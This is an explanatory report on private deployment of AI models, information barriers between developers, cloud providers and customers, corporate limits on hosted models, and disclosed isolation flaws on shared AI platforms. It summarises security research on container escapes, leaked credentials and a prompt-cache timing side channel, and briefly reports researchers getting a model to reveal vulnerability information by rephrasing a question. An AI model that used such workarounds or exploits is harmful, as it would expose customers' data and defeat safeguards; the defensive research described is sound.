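# Private deployment of AI and information barriers between model developers and cloud providers

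## Who can see what when an AI model runs on someone else's computers

A large AI model usually runs in a data centre that belongs neither to the company that trained it nor to the people who use it. A bank that wants a summary of a contract sends the text over the internet to rented machines, where a copy of the model writes the summary. Whoever runs those machines could read the contract and copy the model. One response is private deployment, running the model on infrastructure reserved for one organisation. Another is an information barrier, which is any contractual, organisational or technical arrangement that stops information held by one party or department from reaching another.

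### The parties, and how their roles overlap

The model developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains the model and owns its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), owns or runs the servers and the platform. The customer sends in data and uses the answers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, uses the same division, except that an organisation that trains an existing model further on its own data may own the adapted version. A bank, for example, can therefore have weights to protect as well.

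Some cloud providers rent out machines, and the developer builds its own service on them. Others run the model themselves and sell access to it, as Amazon does with Bedrock, Google with Vertex AI and Microsoft with its Azure AI services. The arrangement determines whose staff and software handle the text that customers send.

Companies also play several roles at once. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) covers the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, but they also compete with it, have invested in it and buy its models. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much computing it needs, which "could inform their competitive strategies". A prospectus lists whatever might go wrong,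 so the warning is evidence that suppliers could use information this way, but not that any of them has.

SpaceX, which builds the Grok models, is a newer case. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting AI computing to those two companies. Google also rents computing to Anthropic in a separate deal.

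Anthropic has begun to lease data centres of its own, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, to depend less on competitors. Forlini reported that outside partners will still secure the buildings and power and manage the sites, so the programme removes competitors from the machine room but not all outsiders.

### What each party wants to keep private

The developer's most important secret is the model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. The architecture, which is the order and layout of the mathematical operations that use the weights, goes with them. The developer also has secrets about how it made the model, including the training data, the methods and the results of tests, even those the model failed. These don't have to be on the machines that answer customers' questions, but they are on a provider's machines if the developer trained or tested the model there. They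 would be valuable to a provider that has its own models.

The customer cares about prompts and outputs. A prompt often contains more than the user typed, because the software around a model may add documents from the customer's files. The service may also cache parts of earlier prompts to avoid processing them again.

Usage records get less attention. They show who sent requests, when, how many and how large. A cloud provider can hardly do without them, because *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists metering as an essential characteristic of a cloud. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, in *How to Think About the Privacy of Cloud-Based AI*, compares such records to the outside of an envelope. An encrypted messaging service cannot read a message, but it may know the sender,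 the recipient, the time and the size. A sudden run of long requests from a bank's mergers team could hint at a deal. A rival could use a developer's total computing use to work out how fast the developer's sales are growing, which is close to the worry in Anthropic's prospectus.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the cloud provider wants to host the service while assuring the model owner and the data owner that it cannot access their weights or data. This assurance matters especially when the provider also builds models, because its best customers may be its competitors.

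### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

Cloud services routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit, so someone who steals a disk or taps a cable can't read it. But the data normally has to be decrypted while the model is computing on it.

A model turns a prompt into a list of numbers and passes the list through many layers of arithmetic. A typical step is

y = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list coming in, W and b are weights, f is a simple fixed function and y is the list that goes on to the next step. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and one input is 4. The processor has to multiply them and get 2. If an ordinary cipher has turned the 0.5 into 83 and the 4 into 17, their product is 1,411, and no key will turn that back into 2. So the machine must first decrypt both the weights and the input, and the answer comes out in readable form as well.

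Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them and get the right answer, which is also encrypted. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that it was not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI models require. The largest models then had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters.

The bank's software encrypts the contract's text and sends it to the provider. In the common arrangement, the provider's gateway decrypts the request, checks the account, records the size for billing and forwards the decrypted text to a server. That server has already fetched the encrypted weights from storage, obtained the key and loaded the weights into memory in readable form, so the contract and the weights are now both readable in the server's memory. The answer goes back through the gateway, which encrypts it before sending it to the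 bank. Copies of the text may remain in a log or a cache.

The table shows what each party could read if the service encrypted its disks and network links and there were no other barriers.

| | Bank (customer) | Model developer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | No; it gets only answers | Yes; it owns them | Yes, from the server's memory |
| The contract and the answer | Yes | Yes, if it runs the service or can reach the servers or logs | Yes, at the gateway, in memory and in logs |
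| Training data, methods and test results | Only what the developer publishes | Yes | Yes, if training or testing took place on its machines |
| Usage records | Its own | Those of every customer, if it runs the service | Those of every customer, and the developer's total use of computing |

The people with privileged access at a cloud provider include support staff and those who run the host machines, storage, network and data centre, according to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the chipmaker's guidance on protected deployments. An intruder who takes over one of their accounts can see the same data. NVIDIA also includes the developer of the application that sits between the user and the model. That developer, which may be neither the bank nor the cloud provider, handles the bank's prompts before they reach the model.

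### Public cloud, private deployment and the air gap

The bank could start by changing where the model runs. In a public cloud, many customers share a provider's hardware and services. The provider reassigns machines as demand shifts, and a customer generally does not know exactly where its work is running. Mell and Grance define a private cloud as infrastructure for the exclusive use of a single organisation. Under this definition, the bank would not share the machines with other customers, but a third party may still own and operate them, on or off the bank's premises.

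Dedicated hardware, meaning physical machines that a provider sets aside for one customer, has the same limit. It removes the risk that a fault in the partition between two customers exposes one to the other, but the provider's administrators still have access. An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world, also shuts out remote administrators. It does not stop someone in the room from getting into the system, or people from carrying files in and out on a drive.

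If the bank runs the model in its own data centre, with its own staff, the contract never leaves the bank. But the developer's weights are now exposed to the bank, because they are on its machines and its administrators have the access that the cloud provider's administrators had before. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give this as one reason for a developer to want technology that hides weights from the owner of the hardware. A model whose weights anyone may download avoids the problem, since its weights aren't secret.

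### Four kinds of information barrier

Information barriers come from finance. According to Dolgopolov's *Insider Trading, Chinese Walls, and Brokerage Commissions*, a 1968 decision by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against the brokerage Merrill Lynch gave rise to walls between departments of one firm. The barriers between developers, providers and customers fall into roughly four kinds, presented here in order from the most trust required to the least.

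A contractual promise leaves the other party able to look at the data, so the customer must rely on its word. Typically, a provider promises not to train models on the bank's prompts. Ng points out that a provider can keep this promise, and keep the data from outsiders, while its own employees read the prompts. "Training" also covers different practices. A generative model trained on customers' text may reproduce some of it, whereas using the text only to adjust a few settings, such as the learning rate, is very unlikely to leak anything. A stricter promise, that no human will look at the data, normally has exceptions for court orders and for material that a safety filter has flagged.

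The Merrill Lynch case began with a broken promise of this sort. According to the SEC's account in Institutional Investor's *A Crime Foretold*, a Merrill employee received confidential earnings figures from the company Douglas and agreed to discuss them with only two named colleagues, but told others in the firm. The bad news then reached a few institutional investors while Merrill was still advising other investors to buy the stock.

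Separating staff makes such a lapse harder by keeping the information away from people who could use it. Brokerage practices in an SEC staff report summarised by JD Supra include monitoring key cards and network access rights to confirm that only authorised staff could enter sensitive areas. A cloud company might likewise bar the engineers who keep a rival's model running from working with the team that trains its own. Outsiders still have to trust the company to police itself, a weakness shared by the financial version, which one definition quoted by Dolgopolov calls "a self-enforced informational barrier".

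Access controls run by the provider use software to block unauthorized access. The developer stores its weights in encrypted form, and the provider's key-management service releases the key only to approved programs. The bank can protect stored documents in the same way. These controls are stronger than a rule in a staff handbook, but somebody can always change the settings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account on AWS, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and identifies the key that protects them. The attacker then edits the policy to become an approved user and decrypts the weights without having to break the encryption. A developer can remove the risk of that policy edit by running its own key service on its own machine, but it then has to build the service securely and protect the connection to it.

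Some providers go further and design their systems so that their own operators cannot access them. Amazon says its Nitro servers work this way and has written this into its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find such a design hard to check, though a third party has reviewed Amazon's. That review gives customers better grounds for trust, but they still have to trust someone.

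A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that keeps memory encrypted and inaccessible to the machine's owner while a program runs. It can also produce a signed statement proving which software it is running. For example, a bank's computer checks that statement before sending a contract, then encrypts the contract so that only the program inside the environment can open it. The gateway that relays the contract cannot read it. The model's developer can make the same check before releasing the key to its weights.

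The bank no longer has to trust the provider's administrators with the contents of the contract, but it does have to trust the chip's design and the program inside. NVIDIA acknowledges remaining risks from flaws in the code that runs the model, an application that logs the prompts itself, a compromised administrator of the key-release system, and physical attack. The provider can still switch the machine off. It can also see when the bank's requests arrive and roughly how large they are, because it has to route them and send a bill.

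## Why Nvidia, Palantir and other companies limited their use of hosted models

A hosted model is one that its developer or a cloud provider runs for customers. The developer normally promises not to train on customers' data, but in 2026 several large companies decided that this promise was not enough for their most sensitive work.

### Who restricted what

The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* made the restrictions public on September 14, 2026. According to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), Nvidia allows Anthropic's models only for less sensitive tasks and relies on its own Nemotron models for internal work. For example, its staff use Fable, Anthropic's flagship model, on open-source software, and Nemotron to monitor the company's supply chain, according to a Chinese summary,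 观察者网's *英伟达限制员工使用Claude* (2026).

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works mainly for the US government, barred its employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, was bargaining for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through its own software. Zero data retention means that the provider does not store prompts and outputs once the model has answered.

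Nvidia and Booz Allen based their limits on how sensitive the work was, and neither is reported to have banned Claude altogether. Google, which sells access to Claude on its cloud, lets all its engineers use the model, according to 观察者网. The Information relied on people familiar with the matter, and none of the companies immediately responded to Reuters. In its story, Reuters first wrote that the companies "could restrict" their use, then described limits already in force. The reports are therefore stronger evidence that the companies were worried than of the exact rules they set.

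The companies mainly feared that developers would train models on their intellectual property, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) found that some executives worried that their "secret sauce" would reach competitors through a future model, or that OpenAI and Anthropic would build competing products themselves. The immediate trigger was Anthropic's decision in June to keep Fable prompts and outputs for 30 days to detect misuse.

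Meta limited its use of hosted coding tools because of concerns about their output. Mann's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* describes internal rules for engineers who use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and developers commonly forbid customers to build competing models that way. One Meta memo told teams to pause some tasks in case the tools' output got into Meta's training data and caused a dispute with its partners.

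### Nadella's "reverse information paradox"

Two months before the September report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had published a general argument for this kind of caution. It starts from a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Suppose an inventor wants to sell a cheaper way of making a chemical. A buyer can't judge what the method is worth without learning it, but once the buyer has learned it, they no longer need to pay. Arrow saw this as one reason markets invest too little in research. A patent partly solves the problem by letting the inventor disclose the method and still own it.

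In "The Reverse Information Paradox", posted on X on July 12, 2026, Nadella argued that the risk falls on the buyer rather than the seller. According to PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how*, which follows the essay closely, a company that buys access to a model has to reveal what it knows to get useful answers, and reveal more to get better ones. It therefore pays, in Nadella's words, "once with money, and again with something even more valuable". An insurer that wants help with claims, for instance, has to explain how its best adjusters recognise a suspicious one.

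Buyers keep disclosing information as they use the model, through what Nadella calls "exhaust": their prompts, the tools that AI agents use on their behalf, and especially their corrections. If an adjuster repeatedly tells the model that a certain kind of repair bill is normal, the corrections add up to professional judgement that may not be in any manual. Nadella argues that the seller keeps learning about the buyer this way, while the buyer finds out very little about what the seller has learned. He also finds it ironic that developers train on public data under fair use and reserve the right to learn from customers' usage, but restrict distillation of their own models. He concludes that if learning flows only to the developers, the profits will too.

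He proposes a boundary around each company that nothing crosses without its consent, including the data generated by its use of models. Inside it, the company would keep its records, corrections, private tests of what counts as a good answer, and any weights it has adapted. It should also be able to continue working with other models if it loses access to one.

Nadella's analogy with Arrow is loose because Arrow's buyer can use the secret on hearing it, whereas a developer must do more before an adjuster's corrections change its general model. According to Friedman's reply to Nadella, *Closed Source AI Models are not Trojan Horses*, the developer must log the exchange, keep it, select it for training and use it in a later update. A contract can forbid these steps, but Arrow's seller does not yet have a contract with a buyer. PPC Land notes that Nadella cites no research measuring how much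 value passes to developers through exhaust.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, had been blunter on CNBC on July 1, saying that AI companies "are stealing" their customers' "weights and alpha", according to Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data*. Alpha is a finance term for an investor's edge over the market, and Karp uses it for the data and methods that give a business its advantage. He said that customers want to own their computing, models and data. Nadella quoted him approvingly.

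Both men's companies also sell products that address this worry. Reuters reported that Microsoft was using it to win customers for isolated cloud environments and its own AI products. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, points out that Microsoft sells the kind of private environment and model-switching software that Nadella recommends, and that it has put billions into both OpenAI and Anthropic. Palantir markets its Foundry platform as a way for a company to use any model without exposing its alpha. Capital Brief's *Palantir and Nvidia launch sovereign AI operating system architecture* reported that the two companies had also designed a system that covers everything from data-centre hardware to applications. Around the time of that launch, Karp told CNBC that Palantir was still using Claude. None of this refutes the argument, but it is a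 reason to look for evidence from people with less commercial interest in it.

### What the developers say they do with the data

OpenAI and Anthropic reply that they do not train on business customers' data by default. Friedman compared this claim with their published terms. OpenAI may use customer content to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but it needs the customer's explicit agreement to use that content to improve its services. Anthropic's terms forbid it to train on customer content from its commercial services. Either company would breach its contract if it secretly trained a general model on the insurer's prompts.

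The terms make an exception for feedback. A user who presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in Claude may send Anthropic the whole conversation, which it can then use for research or training. The promise therefore covers a correction that an adjuster types into the chat, but may not if the adjuster also rates the answer. Administrators of business accounts can switch the buttons off. Employees who use personal accounts for work may fall under consumer terms, which give less protection.

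Both developers also collect metadata, or information about how customers use a service. OpenAI says it uses this only "to better understand how our services are used". Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises its data. Tom's Hardware reports that the developers do not train their models on the metadata, but that it is hard to find out exactly what it contains. Reuters adds that the developers use it to improve their products.

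That leaves the fear of competition largely unaddressed. A developer might be able to decide whether to build a product for insurers without reading any claims, just by knowing that insurers' use had tripled in a year and that most of it involved long documents. Aggregation hides individual insurers but preserves this kind of pattern. Many security experts told Forlini that developers may have such indirect ways of learning from their customers, but she cites no case in which a developer has used them.

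### Reasons to run a model privately

Nadella and Karp emphasise the need to protect know-how. Private deployment largely does this if the company uses its own machines to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The prompts then never reach an outside developer. For example, Nvidia uses Nemotron, a model it built itself, for supply-chain monitoring. On rented machines, the cloud provider may still have access. Friedman warns that a company can also run an open model badly, with weak access controls or software that sends data back to an outside supplier.

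Lawyers, doctors and banks also have legal duties of secrecy. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association tells lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into an AI tool that learns from its users. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that legal privilege did not protect documents a defendant had prepared with Claude. One ground was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to third parties, so the defendant could not expect confidentiality. A private model would have removed that ground, but not another, that Claude is not a lawyer. Private deployment also does not relieve a law firm of its duty to keep one client's papers away from colleagues who act for a rival.

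A court can also override a developer's promise to delete data. In May 2025 the judge handling pretrial matters in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with a zero-retention agreement. An order against a developer would not cover the data of a company that runs its own model, although a court could still demand any logs that company keeps.

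A related problem is that foreign governments may be able to get customers' data from the provider. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French approval, though he said this had never happened. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American courts require American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Dedicated machines in Paris would not solve this if an American company ran them, but a French company could avoid using an American provider by running an open-weight model in its own data centre.

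Whether private deployment saves money depends on how much a company uses the model. Let F be the monthly cost of its hardware and staff, p the price of a hosted model per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill), and c the extra cost, such as electricity, of processing a million tokens itself. If the two models do the job equally well, the company breaks even at

V = F / (p − c)

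million tokens a month. With invented figures of $90,000 for F, $5 for p and $1 for c, V is 22,500, or 22.5 billion tokens a month. Below that the hosted model is cheaper, and machines that stand idle at night and at weekends make the target harder to reach. Meta, with its enormous engineering staff, is one company that wants to replace expensive outside coding tools with its own, according to Mann. Latency, the delay before an answer arrives, is just as uncertain. A model in the same building avoids the trip across the internet, but slower hardware can easily lose the time again.

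The last reason is the risk of losing access. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, prompted the ban. They got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took the result to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor. It restored the models on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

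For nearly three weeks, customers could not use a product they had built into their work, and nothing in their own contracts or security could have prevented it. The Pentagon had already had to plan for losing Anthropic's models because it broke with the company in March over military uses of Claude. By mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows elsewhere and would no longer depend on one provider. Early in 2026, the research firm Gartner had similarly advised companies, in a note hosted by FedScoop (2026), to separate applications from any one developer's model so that another model could replace it.

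A company with downloaded weights has stronger protection, because nobody can switch its copy off remotely. But the most advanced open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the US government could forbid their use too. Private deployment protects a company less if it runs a closed model under licence, because the developer may have to withdraw the licence. Keeping a second hosted model on standby is a cheaper defence against losing one supplier, but it does not hide the prompts.

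### What private deployment costs

The most obvious drawback is a weaker model. Forlini reports that companies running open models may miss out on the best abilities in areas such as coding and financial analysis. This matters little for sorting invoices, but it could matter a great deal to a security team searching its own code for flaws before an attacker finds them. A small office computer can run some open models, but the most advanced ones require expensive hardware.

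The company also needs staff to patch the software, control who can use it, test the answers and respond when it fails at night. Rob Gregory, security chief at the cybersecurity advisory firm Optiv, described the arrangement to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility". Friedman thinks only a minority of large companies have the staff and equipment to do this alone. Updates also take longer, because a company with its own model has to install each new version and repeat its tests, whereas a developer can upgrade a hosted model for all its customers at once. In return, the company's model doesn't change until the company is ready.

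Figures on how many companies accept these costs come mostly from firms with a stake in the answer. Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many different models, told Nolan that open models accounted for 29% of its traffic in July 2026. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, a backer of Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that open models made up 11% of business use, down from 19% a year earlier. Menlo combined a survey of about 500 US decision-makers with a market model to approximate shares of spending, so cheap models count for less in its figure. Neither number measures private deployment. Requests sent to open models through Vercel's gateway still run on someone else's server, and Friedman notes that Menlo may have undercounted models that companies run themselves. The National CIO Review's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Warns of Enterprise AI Data Risks* cites a more relevant report from Solo.io,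 another software vendor, that its customers are moving to open models on their own premises, but it gives no number.

As a compromise for important work, Friedman recommends that a company keep its own copies of prompts, corrections and tests, and rent whichever model suits the task. This makes it easier to change developers, although the developer or cloud provider still processes the prompts. He accepts that the company may come to depend on Microsoft or Amazon instead, if one of them supplies the software that holds those records and chooses between the models.

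## When isolation on shared AI platforms failed

Nvidia and Palantir worried about what a developer might do with their data. A company that runs AI on a shared platform also has to worry about the platform's other customers. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly found ways to use one customer's account on an AI platform to reach someone else's data or models.

### How a platform keeps its customers apart

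Engineers call each customer of a shared platform a tenant. Suppose two tenants, a bank and a hospital, each run a model on the same platform. The platform normally starts each model in a container, which packages a program with its files and limits what the program can see of the machine. But containers on one machine share the core of its operating system. A program that exploits a flaw in that core, or in the tools that set up containers, may break out of its container and take over the whole machine.

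A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container because it has its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor divides the hardware between virtual machines. An intruder who took over the hospital's operating system would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach the bank. Containers are lighter and start faster, so platforms often put several tenants' containers on the same machine.

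Platforms also rely on access credentials and network rules. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove what a program is allowed to do, and the hospital's program should hold only those that open the hospital's files. Network rules limit which other machines and services the program can contact. Many platforms manage all this with Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Anyone with administrator rights over the cluster can get into every tenant's containers.

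AI services make these barriers harder to maintain because their customers upload models, and a model file can contain a program. A file in pickle, a common format for models, can run commands as soon as the platform loads it. Customers who train models also have to run their own code. A container that runs a model needs the machine's accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, so the platform has to give the container access to that hardware.

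A customer who only sends prompts to a hosted model such as Claude cannot upload a model this way. The bank therefore faces more risk from other customers on a platform that runs anyone's models than on one that serves only the developer's own.

### Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP

In 2024 Wiz, a cloud security company, published the first of three investigations into platforms that run customers' models. Its researchers uploaded an altered copy of the language model GPT-2 to Hugging Face, a site for sharing and running models, and the copy ran their commands when the platform loaded it. Hugging Face scanned pickle files, a model format that can contain code, and marked dangerous ones, but it still ran them because many users depended on the format.

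The boundary around credentials failed next. From inside their container, the researchers obtained the identity of the machine running it, then used that identity to read secrets stored in the cluster. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models.

Wiz found a different weakness in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting AI applications. The system that built the applications could write to a container registry shared by multiple customers, so an intruder could have replaced a customer's application with a tampered version.

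Hugging Face worked with Wiz to reduce both risks and began using Wiz's scanning products. Wiz recommended preventing containers from accessing the machine's identity and requiring a login for the shared store. Wiz described no criminal use of either flaw, but TechTarget reports that in June 2024 Hugging Face detected suspicious activity in Spaces and had to reset keys and tokens. Spaces was therefore a target, though the intruder may have used a different route.

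At Replicate, another platform for running models, the network boundary failed. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a container that shared its network with a second container, which had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue holding many customers' prompts and results. The queue required a password, but the researchers could insert their own commands into that connection because it was already authenticated.

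They tested this on a second account of their own. They read its prompt and the model's answer, and showed that they could change the answer. An attacker could have done the same to the bank, reading a contract and altering the summary the bank received.

Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a post by nickstenning on Replicate's blog, says the company protected its customers within 24 hours by encrypting internal traffic and removing some of the containers' network privileges. The Hacker News (2024) reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. However, an intruder who only listened to the traffic might have left few traces.

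Researchers got furthest in the third case, at the business software company SAP. Customers of SAP AI Core train and run models on SAP's shared machines, and network rules restricted what the researchers' container could reach. Wiz's *SAPwned* explains that SAP blocked most of the dangerous settings but missed one that exempted the container from those rules. The researchers could then access several internal services without logging in, because SAP trusted everything on its internal network.

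The researchers found code and training data in folders sorted by customer. They also gained administrator rights over the cluster, which gave them access to the credentials that customers had given SAP so that their AI jobs could fetch data from Amazon, Microsoft and other services. An attacker who broke into SAP could therefore have reached a customer's accounts with other companies.

SAP fixed the first flaw three weeks after Wiz reported it in January 2024, but Wiz then used two new flaws to get around the fix. SAP finished the fixes in May, and Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

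Dedicated machines might not have solved these problems, because Replicate's queue and SAP's store of credentials were part of the shared systems that managed every customer's work. A bank with its own server on such a platform could still be exposed if its requests passed through a shared queue.

### Nvidia's Container Toolkit

Some flaws affect many platforms because the platforms share software. Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives containers access to Nvidia's accelerators, and the major cloud providers use it in many of their AI services. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* (2025) describes a flaw in one of the toolkit's helper programs, which runs with high privileges on the host machine while a container starts. The helper accepted settings from the container, so a malicious container could make it run an attacker's code.

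Here the container boundary failed. An attacker would gain full control of the host, along with every other customer's data and models on it. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. A firewall around the host would not have been enough, because the danger came from a container the platform had agreed to run.

Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia in May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin. In July, Nvidia published a security bulletin, a corrected version, and a setting that turned off the vulnerable function on machines that could not be updated immediately. The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total". CISA made that entry one day after Wiz published its findings, so it is little evidence of what happened later to machines that nobody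 had updated.

Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024. Wiz argues that platforms should assume containers will fail and put at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, around each customer. An attacker who escaped from a container would still be inside their own virtual machine. A trusted execution environment could also hide the bank's memory from an intruder on the host, though it would not stop every physical attack.

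Wiz sells cloud security and now belongs to Google, which runs a competing AI platform. However, all four companies acknowledged the problems Wiz found, so these findings are more reliable than a vendor's general warnings.

### Newer flaws at Dify and Google

A platform can also expose one customer's data to another without any container failing. *Dify flaws expose cross-tenant AI data, Zafran says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Zafran found four flaws in Dify, a platform for building chatbots and other AI applications. Three of them could expose data across tenants in Dify's cloud service.

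According to SecurityWeek, one flaw in Dify was in a function for monitoring applications, which did not check whether the application belonged to the person making the request. Anyone could sign up for an account and read private chats in other customers' applications. Another flaw let them preview documents that other tenants had uploaded. Stronger containers would not have helped, because Dify's own software was returning the data.

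In the same month, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a flaw in the software that customers use to upload models to Google's Vertex AI. Expert Insights' *Google Vertex AI Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Models And Run Malicious Code* (2026) explains that an outsider could have hijacked another organisation's upload and run code in its cloud environment. The attack required no access to the victim's project and no mistake by the victim. Google has fixed the flaw.

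### What a fast answer reveals about someone else's prompt

Customers who never upload a model can still leak information to one another through the prompt cache, because the service answers faster when a new prompt begins the same way as a cached one. A promise not to train on customers' data does not cover this leak.

If all customers share one cache, an unusually fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether real services leaked information this way. The Stanford researchers sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from a "victim" account. They then sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical from an "attacker" account and measured the time until the answer began. For comparison, they timed new random prompts.

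They collected 250 timings of each kind and measured the largest gap between the two sets:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F_hit(t) is the share of repeated prompts whose answers had begun by time t, and F_miss(t) is the same share for new prompts. D is the largest gap between the two shares at any time. If answers had begun within 0.3 seconds for 80% of the repeated prompts but only 10% of the new ones, D would be at least 0.7. Without a shared cache, the two sets of timings should be similar and D should be small. The researchers required a result that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests, and with this many timings a D of about 0.3 is enough.

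In September and October 2024, researchers tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight. At seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. At OpenAI and Azure, this was an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as documented.

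A negative result on the timing test did not prove that a provider had no cache. The test missed DeepSeek's cache, which the company had publicly announced. The researchers used other information from the service to confirm that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

An attacker could exploit the leak only by guessing how the victim's prompt began, and Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct unknown prompts in practice. One wrong token spoils the match, and every guess the attacker sends may enter the cache and distort the next measurement. Detection also became unreliable for short prompts. The researchers thought a known form with only a few personal details to fill in might be an easier target.

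Information also leaked from the developer to its customers. OpenAI's embedding model reused cached results when prompts began the same way, which indicated that it was a decoder-only transformer, a design in which each token draws only on those before it. OpenAI had not disclosed this. Separate caches for each user would protect customers' prompts, but users could still learn about the architecture by timing the responses to their own prompts.

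The researchers notified the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service. Separate caches should slow responses only slightly, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening.

### The record of self-managed servers

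A company that runs its own model avoids sharing a provider's queue and cache with other customers, but it may lose track of what it is running. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* (2025) points out that any developer can install a model on a virtual machine without telling the security team, whereas a managed service usually has central records of which models are running and who can use them. The company also loses the checks that cloud providers make on models before running them. Palo Alto Networks sells a product that looks for self-managed models, but other researchers have found many unprotected ones.

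SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, reports the largest count. Over 293 days, the project found 175,108 internet-accessible computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. Nearly half of the computers offered models that could use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. An outsider might be able to ask such a model for a company's internal documents.

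SentinelLABS traced about a third of the 175,000 computers to home and telecom networks, so the total is not a count of companies that had left their models open. It saw 36% of the computers only once. About 23,000 kept reappearing and accounted for most of the activity.

In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr describes a smaller scan in which the security company Intruder tested whether strangers could use the models. It sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and about 31% answered without requiring a login. Marr compares this with 18% in a Cisco study from September 2025, but the two figures do not establish a trend because Intruder chose its targets partly by web addresses containing terms such as "ai" and "llm". Intruder also found more than 90 open systems for managing AI agents, in sectors including government and finance. Some exposed their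 prompts and workflows.

Attackers look for such servers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (2026) describes decoys that the company set up to look like self-managed AI services. Intruders mined cryptocurrency on them and searched for the keys to commercial models. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different developers' models, can hold a company's keys for all of them. Many popular AI tools require no login when first installed, and Wiz advises companies to treat any such tool on the open internet as already compromised.

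The public evidence of actual attacks is therefore stronger for self-managed systems than for the shared platforms that Wiz broke into. But decoys measure attackers' interest and cannot show how often companies lose data. Wiz estimates that 63% of organisations host their own models. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that 68% of those get at least some models through other companies' software, so their security teams may not know about every model they run.

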